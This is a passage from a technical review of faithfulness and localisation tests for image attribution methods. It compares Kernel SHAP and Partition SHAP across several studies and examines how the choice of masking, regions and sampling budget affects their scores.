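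ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, addresses the problem by also hiding the top-ranked pixels in the training images and training a new model on these masked images. The masked test images then resemble the new model's training data, so a drop in accuracy must come from lost information. But ROAR tests the new model, while the heat map explains the original one. If ROAR hides one ear in every dog picture, the new model can learn to use the other ear, and the hidden ear will look unimportant even if the original model relied on it. ROAR also needs a separate training run for each combination of explanation method and fraction of hidden pixels.

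ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original model and fills each hidden pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, so the model gets less information from the outline of the hole. This can change the result. When Danese and colleagues removed a component from their method, WaFR, its deletion score on ResNet-50 improved by 0.012, but its ROAD score changed by no more than about 0.001. The apparent improvement probably came from the shape of the holes.

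*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) takes another approach. It measures only how far the prediction shifts towards one specific, plausible class, because a damaged image can push the prediction towards almost any class.

### The choice of masking value

In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the choice of masking affects which pixel matters most. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and weight 1, and another has the value 0.1 and weight 2, setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.2 respectively, so deletion should hide the 0.9 pixel first. If the test adds random noise instead, the effect depends on the weights and not the pixel values, so the pixel with weight 2 has twice the effect. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, different explanation methods are optimal under these two kinds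 of masking, so no ranking can be best under both unless the two methods rank the pixels the same way.

The same happens with real networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the masking value. The insertion ranking was much more stable over 11 masking values. They also found that none of the usual masking values both removes information and produces normal-looking images. Inpainting, which fills holes with plausible content, didn't solve the problem either. They propose an artificial image optimised so that the features in the model's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off but makes the test specific to one model.

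*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each superpixel with its own average colour hides less from the model than painting all superpixels in one colour, and that it hides even less as the superpixels get smaller and more uniform. With this kind of masking, a deletion curve that barely falls may therefore mean only that the evidence is still visible.

The usual precaution is to repeat the test with different kinds of masking. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred masking. An average is harder to manipulate than a score from a single chosen masking value, but it can hide differences in ranking. If method X wins with black masking and method Y wins with blurred masking, the separate results are more informative than their mean.

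### When the test resembles the explainer

SHAP's benchmark passes the explainer's own masker to the test, so both hide pixels with the same inpainting algorithm. The test can reasonably check whether Partition SHAP's limited search has found the regions that matter under that masking. But it is a poor way to compare Partition SHAP with a method that replaces hidden pixels with grey, because the two methods explain how the model responds to different kinds of masking, and only Partition SHAP's matches the test.

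Danese and colleagues introduced a similar advantage by running Partition SHAP with blurred masking and starting their insertion test from a blurred image. They also explained the logit on ImageNet but used the probability for the deletion and insertion curves, so a region can correctly receive a high attribution without affecting the curves.

The shape of the hidden regions has a similar effect. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, compares 17 methods on images, including Occlusion, which slides a square over the image and records the change in the score. Occlusion ranked 3rd in Region Perturbation, which hides square patches, but 15th in deletion and 16th in pixel flipping, which both hide single pixels.

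No masking is neutral, so the fairest comparison gives both explainers the same masking value and regions, then tests them with that masking and at least one other. Testing with the same masking checks the estimate, and testing with a different masking checks whether the result still holds.

### Ties, region sizes and tiny objects

Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels gives only 50 different values to 50,176 pixels. An average superpixel has about 1,000 pixels, so it takes two deletion steps to hide one, and the map doesn't determine which half to hide first. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* breaks ties row by row, so the upper part of a superpixel is hidden before the lower part. If half-hidden superpixels affect the model's output, this arbitrary choice affects the score. Partition SHAP's uniform rectangles have the same problem. A test can average over several random orders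 or hide one whole superpixel per step.

Unequal region sizes can also distort deletion results. Suppose a superpixel of 2,000 pixels adds 0.3 to the model's score and one of 500 pixels adds 0.2, independently of each other. Deletion tracks the score against the number of pixels removed, so the best order starts with the smaller superpixel, which has more effect per pixel. But if software gives every pixel its superpixel's full Shapley value, the larger one comes first, and the map gets a worse result even though both Shapley values are exact. Dividing each value by the number of pixels in its superpixel fixes this. Partition SHAP already does this when it spreads credit evenly over a rectangle.

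In large images, steps of one percent can be too coarse. One percent of an 8,192 by 8,192 image is about 671,000 pixels, while a lesion of 64 by 64 pixels has only 4,096. The test therefore removes the lesion in the first step whether a map ranks it first or behind 600,000 irrelevant pixels, and both maps get the same curve. Danese and colleagues instead space the steps logarithmically, from $2^{-18}$ of the image (256 pixels here) up to the whole image. The area under the curve then gives equal weight to each doubling of the hidden part, so half the score depends on the top 0.2 percent of pixels. This suits a search for small lesions, but the score barely measures how well a map ranks everything else.

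All these tests can also give similar scores to maps that highlight very different amounts of the image. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares a focused map of a handwritten digit with one that also marks features the model clearly doesn't use. A person would draw quite different conclusions about the model from the two maps, but both had a deletion score of 0.118, and the worse map had a slightly better insertion score, 0.986 against 0.981.

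### How far do the tests agree?

If the tests all measured the same property, with some noise, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues checked this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, using 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness. They scored nine explanation methods and three dummy methods that ignore the model: random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet with two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one network.

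No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three settings. Faithfulness Correlation and a similar metric, Faithfulness Estimate, came closest, with Kendall correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. Kendall's correlation compares how two rankings order each pair of methods, with 1 for complete agreement. The tests ranked only 12 maps and corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that two metrics are unrelated. The masking value had a clearer effect on pixel flipping, where some values produced rankings that correlated below 0.2 with each other. For Selectivity, which hides patches of 14 by 14 pixels instead of scattered pixels, these correlations all stayed above 0.85.

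None of the faithfulness metrics reliably ranked all three dummies at the bottom. The central blob is a debatable control because photographers tend to place the subject in the middle, so the blob often covers real evidence. The random map does not have this problem, yet pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked it well on ResNet-50.

LATEC, a larger benchmark that Klein and colleagues published in 2024, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on images, 3D scans and point clouds. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics did so in only 44 percent of cases on average. The figure was 100 percent for Expected Gradients, a method that averages the model's gradients, and zero for Occlusion.

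For Kernel SHAP it was 78 percent, and most metrics ranked the method near the bottom. But Klein and colleagues ran it with 10 samples on a grid of 196 patches, which requires at least 195 samples just for a unique solution. The metrics' agreement therefore applies to a very poor estimate and is not evidence about Kernel SHAP with an adequate number of samples.

Klein and colleagues also found that similar procedures give similar rankings. Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion tended to agree, while ROAD correlated negatively with them. Choosing ROAD over deletion can therefore reverse a ranking, but the negative correlation doesn't show which test to trust. Although ROAD was designed to fix problems with deletion, its result depends on how much noise the user adds, and Klein and colleagues calculated each result from only 50 images. They recommend using many different metrics and reporting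 the spread along with the average rank. This guards against picking a convenient metric, but five variants of deletion would still outweigh one ROAD result in the average.

Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct ranking. They show that widely used criteria can favor opposite explanations of the same output, and attribute this to choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. In the dog example, "the head matters most" and "the head contributes 2/3 of the score" are different claims. Deletion tests only the ranking, which is what someone needs to decide which region to inspect. Infidelity tests the amounts, which are needed to divide up the score. This difference explains part of the disagreement, but a test that gives random noise a good score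 is still flawed.

### Why localisation is a different question

Localisation tests compare the heat map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object, so they don't need masked images. The Pointing Game counts a hit if the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. Its energy-based version calculates the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's box.

A good localisation score shows that the map highlights what the annotator marked, which isn't necessarily what the model used. Suppose a model recognises speedboats by their white wake. A faithful map would highlight the wake and fail the Pointing Game, while a map that outlines the boat would pass even if the model doesn't use the boat. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the model relies on a spurious cue, and finding such cues is one of the main reasons to explain a model.

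A method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. Danese and colleagues assembled grids of four photographs from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the right photograph, which would be 0.25 by chance. h-Shap scored 0.797, but on single images with ResNet-50 it had the worst deletion and insertion scores of the 12 existing methods. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's scores, got 0.280 on the grids but had the best insertion score.

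Part of this gap comes from how the tests are scored. h-Shap gives equal credit to every region it keeps, so its map provides little ranking for the deletion test. RISE spreads positive values over most of the image, so any one area can hold only a small share of the total. On photographs of industrial defects, the share of RISE's attribution inside the defect's bounding box rose from 0.021 to 0.585 when Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1 percent of pixels.

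The two questions are more nearly the same when the researcher controls what the model can use. Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard pattern among other textures, and kept only scenes in which the network gave the correct answer both with and without the checkerboard. The evidence is then very likely located where the pattern is, and a map that highlights somewhere else is probably wrong. The same can't be assumed for photographs, because a network trained on them can learn to use anything that tends to appear alongside the object.

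## Which method scores better when the two are tested side by side?

Partition SHAP gets better deletion and insertion scores than Kernel SHAP in most comparisons in two 2026 studies (Danese et al.; Prabhakaran et al.). Kernel SHAP does better on some localisation tests. But neither study used the same image regions for both methods, and Danese et al. also gave Partition SHAP five times as many forward passes on photographs, so these differences may explain part of Partition SHAP's lead.

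### Ordinary photographs

Danese and colleagues compared their own method, WaFR, with 12 existing ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They used the methods to explain the predictions of two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG16) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16), which process an image as a grid of patches.

| Network | Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | muFidelity (high is good) |
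|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50 | Partition SHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 |
| VGG16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.386 |
| VGG16 | Partition SHAP | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| ViT-B/16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.219 | 0.674 | 0.213 |
| ViT-B/16 | Partition SHAP | 0.173 | 0.729 | 0.303 |
| DeiT-B/16 | Kernel SHAP | 0.329 | 0.652 | 0.111 |
| DeiT-B/16 | Partition SHAP | 0.248 | 0.697 | 0.225 |

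Partition SHAP scores better than Kernel SHAP in all 12 comparisons. For the transformers, Partition SHAP ran on only the first 250 photographs, but on ResNet-50 those 250 gave almost the same scores as all 1,000.

Maps that ignore the model show how large these gaps are. On ResNet-50, a blob in the centre of the picture has an insertion score of 0.576, so Kernel SHAP improves on it by 0.07 and Partition SHAP by 0.16. On deletion, a random map scores 0.152 on ResNet-50, barely worse than Kernel SHAP, and it beats Kernel SHAP on VGG16. Partition SHAP beats the random map on both networks, even though scattered holes give the random map an advantage.

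This advantage is smaller when measured with ROAD. Partition SHAP's ROAD score of 0.148 on ResNet-50 was the best of the seven existing methods tested, but the paper gives no separate score for Kernel SHAP.

### Unequal settings

The comparison is not like for like:

| Setting | Kernel SHAP | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 50 superpixels | Rectangles of varying size |
| Forward passes | 1,002 | 5,000 |
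| Masking value | Not stated | Blur |

Blurred masking gives Partition SHAP an advantage on insertion, but it is less likely to explain the method's lead on deletion, which starts from the full photograph.

The budget could matter more for deletion. With 5,000 passes, a search that went level by level would divide a 224 by 224 image into 64 squares of 28 by 28 pixels and make more than a quarter of the next splits. With Kernel SHAP's 1,002 passes, it would reach only 32 rectangles, each about one and a half times the size of an average superpixel, and make about a sixth of the next splits. Partition SHAP's adaptive search goes deeper in places, so the larger budget can let it pick out details much smaller than a superpixel. This helps on deletion, because the first few steps can remove exactly those details.

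More passes might not have helped Kernel SHAP much. Danese and colleagues also ran it with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 passes on images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and its localisation scores barely changed. Superpixel size seems to have limited its scores there more than sampling error did.

Kernel SHAP would need many more model evaluations for smaller regions. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compares it with ViT Shapley, a trained network like FastSHAP's explainer. On 100 photographs, Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match that network's accuracy, or about 40,000 with paired sampling. Even then, the correlation with the reference values was just under 0.8 for the target class. A vision transformer usually divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, so 40,000 evaluations would be about 200 per patch, ten times what Danese and colleagues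 used per superpixel.

The extra accuracy improved the explanations. When Kernel SHAP ran until its estimates converged, it beat the trained network on both insertion and deletion. A comparison at 1,002 passes therefore doesn't show how well Kernel SHAP could do with small regions and many more passes.

### Grids of four photographs

The order reverses on Danese and colleagues' grids of four photographs, each from a different class. Kernel SHAP puts 0.846 of its positive attribution for a class on the photograph of that class, and Partition SHAP puts 0.748 there. The model classifies every photograph in a grid with at least 99 percent confidence, so each one almost certainly contains evidence for its class.

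Most of this difference comes from ResNet-50, where Kernel SHAP scores 0.872 and Partition SHAP scores 0.694. On VGG16, the scores are 0.817 and 0.802, and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. Partition SHAP ran on only 100 of the 500 grids per network, but that can't explain a gap as wide as ResNet-50's.

The result is surprising because the grid suits Partition SHAP's tree. The first two cuts of a square image fall on the seams between the photographs, so no later rectangle contains parts of two photographs, whereas a superpixel can.

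Kernel SHAP may have scored better partly because its map was less detailed and the test counts only positive attributions. Suppose a superpixel in the wrong photograph contains one detail that raises the score by 0.2 and another that lowers it by 0.2. Kernel SHAP gives the superpixel zero, which adds no misplaced credit. A finer map gives the two details 0.2 and −0.2, and the test counts the 0.2 as misplaced credit but leaves out the −0.2.

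Single photographs show a similar pattern. Danese and colleagues measured the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box for 50 ImageNet classes with outlined objects. The share was higher for Kernel SHAP than for Partition SHAP on both ViT-B/16 (0.670 against 0.537) and DeiT-B/16 (0.682 against 0.534). However, Partition SHAP's highest-ranked pixel fell on the object more often on ViT-B/16 (0.895 against 0.802) and equally often on DeiT-B/16. Partition SHAP's figures come from 61 photographs and Kernel SHAP's from 247.

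### Defects and tumours in large images

Partition SHAP scores better than Kernel SHAP on small targets in large images. Danese and colleagues used photographs of industrial products with marked defects, from the VisA and Real-IAD datasets, and microscope images of lymph nodes with marked tumours, from CAMELYON16. They tested the microscope images both as square crops and as whole slides.

AUROC in the next table is the chance that a random pixel in the marked area ranks above a random pixel near it, so random ranking scores 0.5. For whole slides, it compares patches instead of pixels. Box share is the share of positive attribution inside the target's bounding box. Deletion uses logarithmic steps and is scaled so that the full image counts as 1 and the fully masked one as 0.

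| Images | Measure | Kernel SHAP | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | AUROC | 0.691 | 0.825 |
| VisA | Box share | 0.116 | 0.377 |
| VisA | Deletion | 0.953 | 0.794 |
| Real-IAD | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.874 |
| Real-IAD | Box share | 0.243 | 0.745 |
| Real-IAD | Deletion | 0.850 | 0.804 |
| CAMELYON16 crops | AUROC | 0.662 | 0.697 |
| CAMELYON16 crops | Box share | 0.148 | 0.244 |
| CAMELYON16 crops | Deletion | 0.837 | 0.750 |
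| CAMELYON16 slides | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.736 |

These averages unfairly favor Partition SHAP, because it hit time or memory limits on the largest images and has no scores for them. On Real-IAD, it ran only at 512 and 1,024 pixels a side, while Kernel SHAP's average also includes 2,048 and 2,992. At the two sizes both methods completed, Kernel SHAP has the higher AUROC (0.880 against 0.859, and 0.896 against 0.889), though the confidence intervals overlap.

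Partition SHAP's advantage in box share is more consistent. On Real-IAD, its box share is 0.771 to Kernel SHAP's 0.520 at 512 pixels, and 0.719 to 0.306 at 1,024. Kernel SHAP's share falls because it uses 50 superpixels at every image size. An average superpixel is about 72 pixels wide in the smaller images and 145 in the larger ones, so more of its credit falls outside a box around a small defect.

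Artificial scenes show the effect of region size more directly. In one test, a small network had to find a checkerboard 32 pixels wide among other patterns:

| Image side | Average superpixel width | Kernel SHAP, AUROC | Partition SHAP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 36 | 0.962 | 0.900 |
| 512 | 72 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| 1,024 | 145 | 0.819 | 0.927 |

Kernel SHAP scores higher than Partition SHAP when its superpixels are not much larger than the target, even though Partition SHAP has five times the budget. It scores lower when a superpixel covers about 20 times the target's area.

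The masking value also affects these results. On VisA, Danese and colleagues reran Kernel SHAP using a very coarse copy of the image as the masking value, with each cell of a 16 by 16 grid replaced by its average colour. This raised Kernel SHAP's AUROC by 0.104, which is most of the 0.134 gap between it and Partition SHAP. Its box share rose by only 0.056, about a fifth of the gap on that measure. On Real-IAD, the same change barely affected AUROC and lowered the box share by 0.039.

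### Whole slides and equal budgets

Kernel SHAP scored a higher AUROC than Partition SHAP on whole slides, 0.778 against 0.736, but the result is not firm. Partition SHAP explained all 45 slides in the test, while Kernel SHAP produced maps for only 38. Comparing each method with WaFR on the slides they share is fairer. Kernel SHAP still does better, trailing WaFR by 0.167 (confidence interval 0.120 to 0.219) against 0.213 (0.181 to 0.248) for Partition SHAP, but the intervals overlap.

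Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP score almost the same on the deletion test with the slides. Kernel SHAP is 0.040 worse than WaFR, and Partition SHAP is 0.046 worse. Removing patches in random order is 0.060 worse than WaFR, so both methods are only slightly better than chance on this test.

On the slides, Kernel SHAP had a budget of 1,002 passes and Partition SHAP had 500. Partition SHAP's lead is clearest where it had 5,000 passes and smaller where it had fewer, which suggests that the budgets explain part of the results.

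Danese and colleagues also ran a test in which each method got about as many passes as WaFR used. The next table shows how far each method fell behind WaFR, so lower numbers are better.

| Images | Side | Passes | Pointing Game, Kernel | Pointing Game, Partition | Box share, Kernel | Box share, Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | 512 | 175 | 0.831 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
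| Artificial scenes | 1,024 | 191 | 0.909 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.816 |
| CAMELYON16 crops | 512 | 316 | 0.075 | 0.212 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| CAMELYON16 crops | 1,024 | 369 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.035 |

Partition SHAP is closer to WaFR in all four comparisons on the artificial scenes, but Kernel SHAP is closer in three of the four on the tumour crops. Both methods missed the target most of the time on the artificial scenes. These budgets are also below or near the bottom of the range that the SHAP library recommends for Partition SHAP. The test measured only localisation, so it doesn't show whether Partition SHAP's lead on deletion and insertion would hold if both methods had the same budget.

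### Five datasets and three networks

Prabhakaran and colleagues set the same budget of 1,024 coalitions for all methods of this kind, although the methods' running times raise doubts about whether each one used it. They tested ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional network) on ImageNet and four more specialised datasets: Galaxy10 (telescope images), EuroSAT (satellite images), TissueMNIST (microscope images of tissue) and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds).

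Prabhakaran and colleagues' results table has no row named Partition SHAP, but it has one called "SHAP-BPT (AA)", where AA presumably stands for axis-aligned. This is almost certainly the method they list as "PartitionSHAP (axis-aligned)", so it estimates Owen values on the usual tree of rectangles. They don't state whether they ran the SHAP library's code or the axis-aligned option in ShapBPT's code, and the two implementations could choose different parts to split.

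Each cell below gives deletion first and insertion second:

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP, superpixels | Axis-aligned tree | Kernel SHAP, shapes (MorphoSHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.223, 0.736 | 0.280, 0.847 | 0.126, 0.876 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.138, 0.776 | 0.083, 0.843 | 0.116, 0.876 |
| EuroSAT | 0.364, 0.616 | 0.384, 0.683 | 0.116, 0.885 |
| Waterbirds | 0.337, 0.890 | 0.280, 0.889 | 0.257, 0.889 |
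| TissueMNIST | 0.157, 0.445 | 0.143, 0.552 | 0.144, 0.820 |

The tree method has higher insertion scores than Kernel SHAP with superpixels on four datasets and nearly the same score on Waterbirds. Its deletion scores are better on three datasets and worse on ImageNet and EuroSAT.

The loss on ImageNet depends on how the paper averages its results for the three networks. A plain mean gives deletion scores of 0.238 for Kernel SHAP and 0.241 for the tree, practically a tie, and insertion scores of 0.743 for Kernel SHAP and 0.794 for the tree. The published ImageNet figures almost exactly match a weighted mean with about five sixths of the weight on ResNet-50, the rest on ConvNeXt-Tiny and none on ViT-B/16. The published figures for the other datasets are plain means.

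The separate results are more informative. Partition SHAP scores better on deletion in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network, and better on insertion in 12. This supports the general direction of Danese and colleagues' results on photographs, and here the two methods were at least meant to have equal budgets.

### Kernel SHAP on shapes

MorphoSHAP's strong scores also belong to Kernel SHAP, since it uses the same estimator with different regions. It works as follows:

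1. Find connected areas that are darker or lighter than a given brightness, for all brightness levels, and fill their holes. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested.
2. Sort the shapes by area and discard any that overlaps the ones already kept by more than half.
3. Label each shape by size and form, for example as a small circle or a large elongated shape.
4. Run Kernel SHAP with the shapes as regions and mid-grey as the masking value.
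5. Colour each pixel by the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it.

The software uses the labels to write a sentence about the most important shapes and to tally which shapes matter for a class across many images. The labels don't affect the Shapley values.

Pixels outside all the shapes always stay visible, so the "empty" coalition is not a fully masked image. This matters for a dataset like Waterbirds, where a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. If the model relies on water that lies outside all the shapes, MorphoSHAP can't attribute any of the prediction to that water.

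A nested shape also stays visible as long as a larger shape around it is visible. For example, revealing a dog's eye changes nothing if the whole head is already visible. The shapes therefore define a different game from 50 separate superpixels, and the Shapley values of the two games estimate different quantities.

MorphoSHAP's lead on deletion and insertion is hard to interpret because Prabhakaran and colleagues test each method on its own units. They hide or reveal one shape at a time for MorphoSHAP, and each shape counts as one step, whatever its size. Suppose an image has five shapes, and one of them covers 60 percent of the picture and contains everything the model needs for a score of 0.9. If the map ranks that shape first, the scores are:

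| How the test counts steps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| One shape per step | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Equal numbers of pixels per step | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The second row assumes that the score changes steadily as the large shape's pixels disappear or appear. Both rows use the same map and model, but counting shapes makes the explanation look much better. This problem affects the usual version of Kernel SHAP far less because superpixels are roughly equal in size.

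Counting units can also make a method look worse. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with Otsu's method, which splits an image into light and dark parts at one brightness threshold. This combination scored 0.406 for deletion and 0.553 for insertion on ImageNet, the worst of the SHAP variants. But with only two regions, the test curve has three points. If the full image scores 0.9, the masked one scores 0, and the score stays within that range, even a perfect ranking can't get below 0.225 on deletion or above 0.675 on insertion.

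The same estimator gets ImageNet deletion scores of 0.126, 0.223 and 0.406 with three kinds of region. Some of that range must come from the test's units, but the range is much wider than the gap between Kernel SHAP on superpixels and the tree.

MorphoSHAP's deletion score also differs within the paper. The main results are 0.126 on ImageNet and 0.116 on EuroSAT, but the standard settings gave 0.244 in follow-up tests on 200 images, half from each dataset. Insertion was almost unchanged, at 0.875. The smaller sample could explain some of the difference in deletion, but probably not a doubling across 200 images and three networks.

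### What people made of the maps

Prabhakaran and colleagues also asked 43 people to judge explanations of 150 ImageNet photographs. Each participant viewed 20 photographs, seeing only the part of each that one explanation ranked highest, and picked the object from four classes or answered "Not sure". Participants named the right class in 91.7 percent of trials with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal gradients, 89.7 percent with MorphoSHAP, 85.6 percent with ShapBPT and 81.6 percent with Partition SHAP.

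The study didn't test Kernel SHAP on superpixels, so its only comparison of the two methods is between Kernel SHAP on shapes and Partition SHAP. Each method showed an area of the picture equal to that of MorphoSHAP's most important shape. However, MorphoSHAP shows one connected shape, while the other methods may show scattered pixels that are harder to recognise. The task also measures whether a person can identify the object from the visible part, not whether the model used that part.

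Participants then saw all four heat maps and chose the one or two that explained the prediction best. MorphoSHAP received 60.1 percent of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6 percent and Grad-CAM 15.2 percent. These shares total 99.9 percent, which leaves nothing for Partition SHAP, although participants saw its map too. The paper also gives 43 participants in one place and 42 in another, and it reports 976 trials, although 43 people judging 20 photographs each would make 860.

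### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Each cell again gives deletion first and insertion second:

| Network | Study | Kernel SHAP, superpixels | Partition SHAP or axis-aligned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Danese and colleagues | 0.142, 0.645 | 0.066, 0.734 |
| ResNet-50 | Prabhakaran and colleagues | 0.227, 0.749 | 0.301, 0.869 |
| ViT-B/16 | Danese and colleagues | 0.219, 0.674 | 0.173, 0.729 |
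| ViT-B/16 | Prabhakaran and colleagues | 0.291, 0.818 | 0.244, 0.771 |

On ResNet-50, the studies agree that Partition SHAP scores better on insertion but disagree about deletion. On ViT-B/16, they agree about deletion but not insertion.

Both studies ran Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels and about 1,000 samples, yet its scores differ by 0.07 to 0.14 between them. The difference must come from something else, such as the masking value, the photographs, the version of the network or the way the test counts steps. The masking value alone can change scores by this much. When Prabhakaran and colleagues varied it for MorphoSHAP, the deletion score ranged from 0.186 with white to 0.337 with black, and the insertion score from 0.786 with black to 0.882 with the image's average colour.

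Partition SHAP's deletion score on ResNet-50 differs much more between the two studies, 0.066 against 0.301. The budget is a likely cause, because Danese and colleagues gave Partition SHAP about five times as many passes, and with a coarser map the deletion test can't remove small details first. But the budget can't explain the whole difference, because on ViT-B/16 Partition SHAP still beat Kernel SHAP on deletion with the smaller budget. Differences in the code or the masking value may also have contributed, but neither study varied one setting at a time for both methods.

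Larger benchmarks do little to settle the disagreement. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets but includes neither Kernel SHAP nor Partition SHAP. The LATEC benchmark of Klein and colleagues includes Kernel SHAP, but with far too few samples.

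## How much do the choice of regions and the way of masking matter?

The choice of regions and masking can matter more than the choice of estimator. In tests that change one component at a time, changing the regions or the sampling rule usually affects the faithfulness score more than changing the attribution formula. The masking value has a more basic effect because it changes which Shapley values are correct.

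### Changing one ingredient at a time

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took apart several methods that hide regions, then recombined their ingredients:

- Regions: a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels.
- Sampling: hide one region at a time, show one at a time, hide each region with probability 1/2, or start with the coalitions that have the fewest regions visible or hidden and work inwards.
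- Budget: 50, 400 or 4,000 forward passes (8,000 for ResNet-50).
- Formula: five ways to turn the scores into attributions, including those of LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE.
- Detail: one value per region, or values that blend smoothly across the borders between regions.

They tested more than 300 combinations on three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took almost a billion forward passes. Their score is equivalent to insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The table gives this score in percentage points for four formulas, averaged over networks, sampling rules and budgets. PDA (prediction difference analysis) assigns each region the average drop in the network's output when that region is hidden.

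| Regions | Detail | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One value per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Blended | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels | One value per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels | Blended | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Within each row, the best and worst formulas are only 0.9 to 1.3 points apart. Replacing the grid with superpixels adds 2.9 points for the SHAP formula, and blending adds 2.1 points on the grid.

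The sampling method had an even larger effect. At the largest budget, the SHAP formula scored 24.0 with random coalitions but 18.8 when sampling started with the smallest and largest coalitions. With 49 regions, even 8,000 passes in that order don't get beyond coalitions with three regions visible or three hidden. This is evidence against taking coalitions strictly in order of weight, as Cafagna and colleagues did, at least with this many regions.

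The formula does matter when there are few samples. With 50 random coalitions, PDA and RISE scored 16.0, but LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8. LIME and SHAP fit regressions with about 50 unknowns, so 50 samples barely determine a solution. PDA and RISE only take averages, which are less sensitive to a small sample.

These results apply to Kernel SHAP only approximately. Pihlgren and Främling give a SHAP formula that multiplies both sides of the regression by the kernel, which squares the weights in the least-squares fit. The formula also doesn't force the attributions to add up to the correct total. They used one masking colour throughout. They chose their score because earlier work had found its rankings stable under different kinds of masking, but Picard and colleagues found that this stability doesn't fully hold with more methods and masking values.

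### The same question on scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found much larger effects of segmentation. They used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents, and changed only the regions. Some regions were boxes that text-recognition software drew around pieces of text. Agreement in the table is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same document.

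| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and the rest of the page | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Superpixels group pixels of similar colour, so they capture little of the layout of a black-and-white page. The grid scores better than SLIC on insertion here, the reverse of the result for photographs, so no kind of region is best for all images.

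The last two rows use the same text boxes and differ only in that the last one adds the rest of the page as one more region, yet insertion falls from 0.764 to 0.179. This is probably because, without the extra region, the paper around the text always stays visible, so the model receives text on a normal page instead of text on black. Part of the advantage of text boxes may therefore come from leaving so much of the image visible.

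The choice of regions also affected whether an explanation exposed a known flaw in the model. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class, and models learn to rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, the text-box explanation ranked the code first in 15. The SLIC explanation ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. This comparison favours the text boxes because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result, but a small code can easily disappear inside a superpixel that is mostly blank paper.

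### A tree that follows the picture

Kernel SHAP can use any regions, and Partition SHAP can use any tree. ShapBPT keeps the Owen recursion but replaces the axis-aligned tree with a binary partition tree, a structure from image segmentation. It builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Start with every pixel as its own part.
2. Calculate a distance for each pair of neighbouring parts.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest distance, then update the distances to its neighbours.
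4. Repeat until one part covers the whole image.

Partition SHAP then goes through the merges in reverse, from the whole image down. Building the tree takes no forward passes, because the distance depends only on the picture:

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\text{clr}^2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

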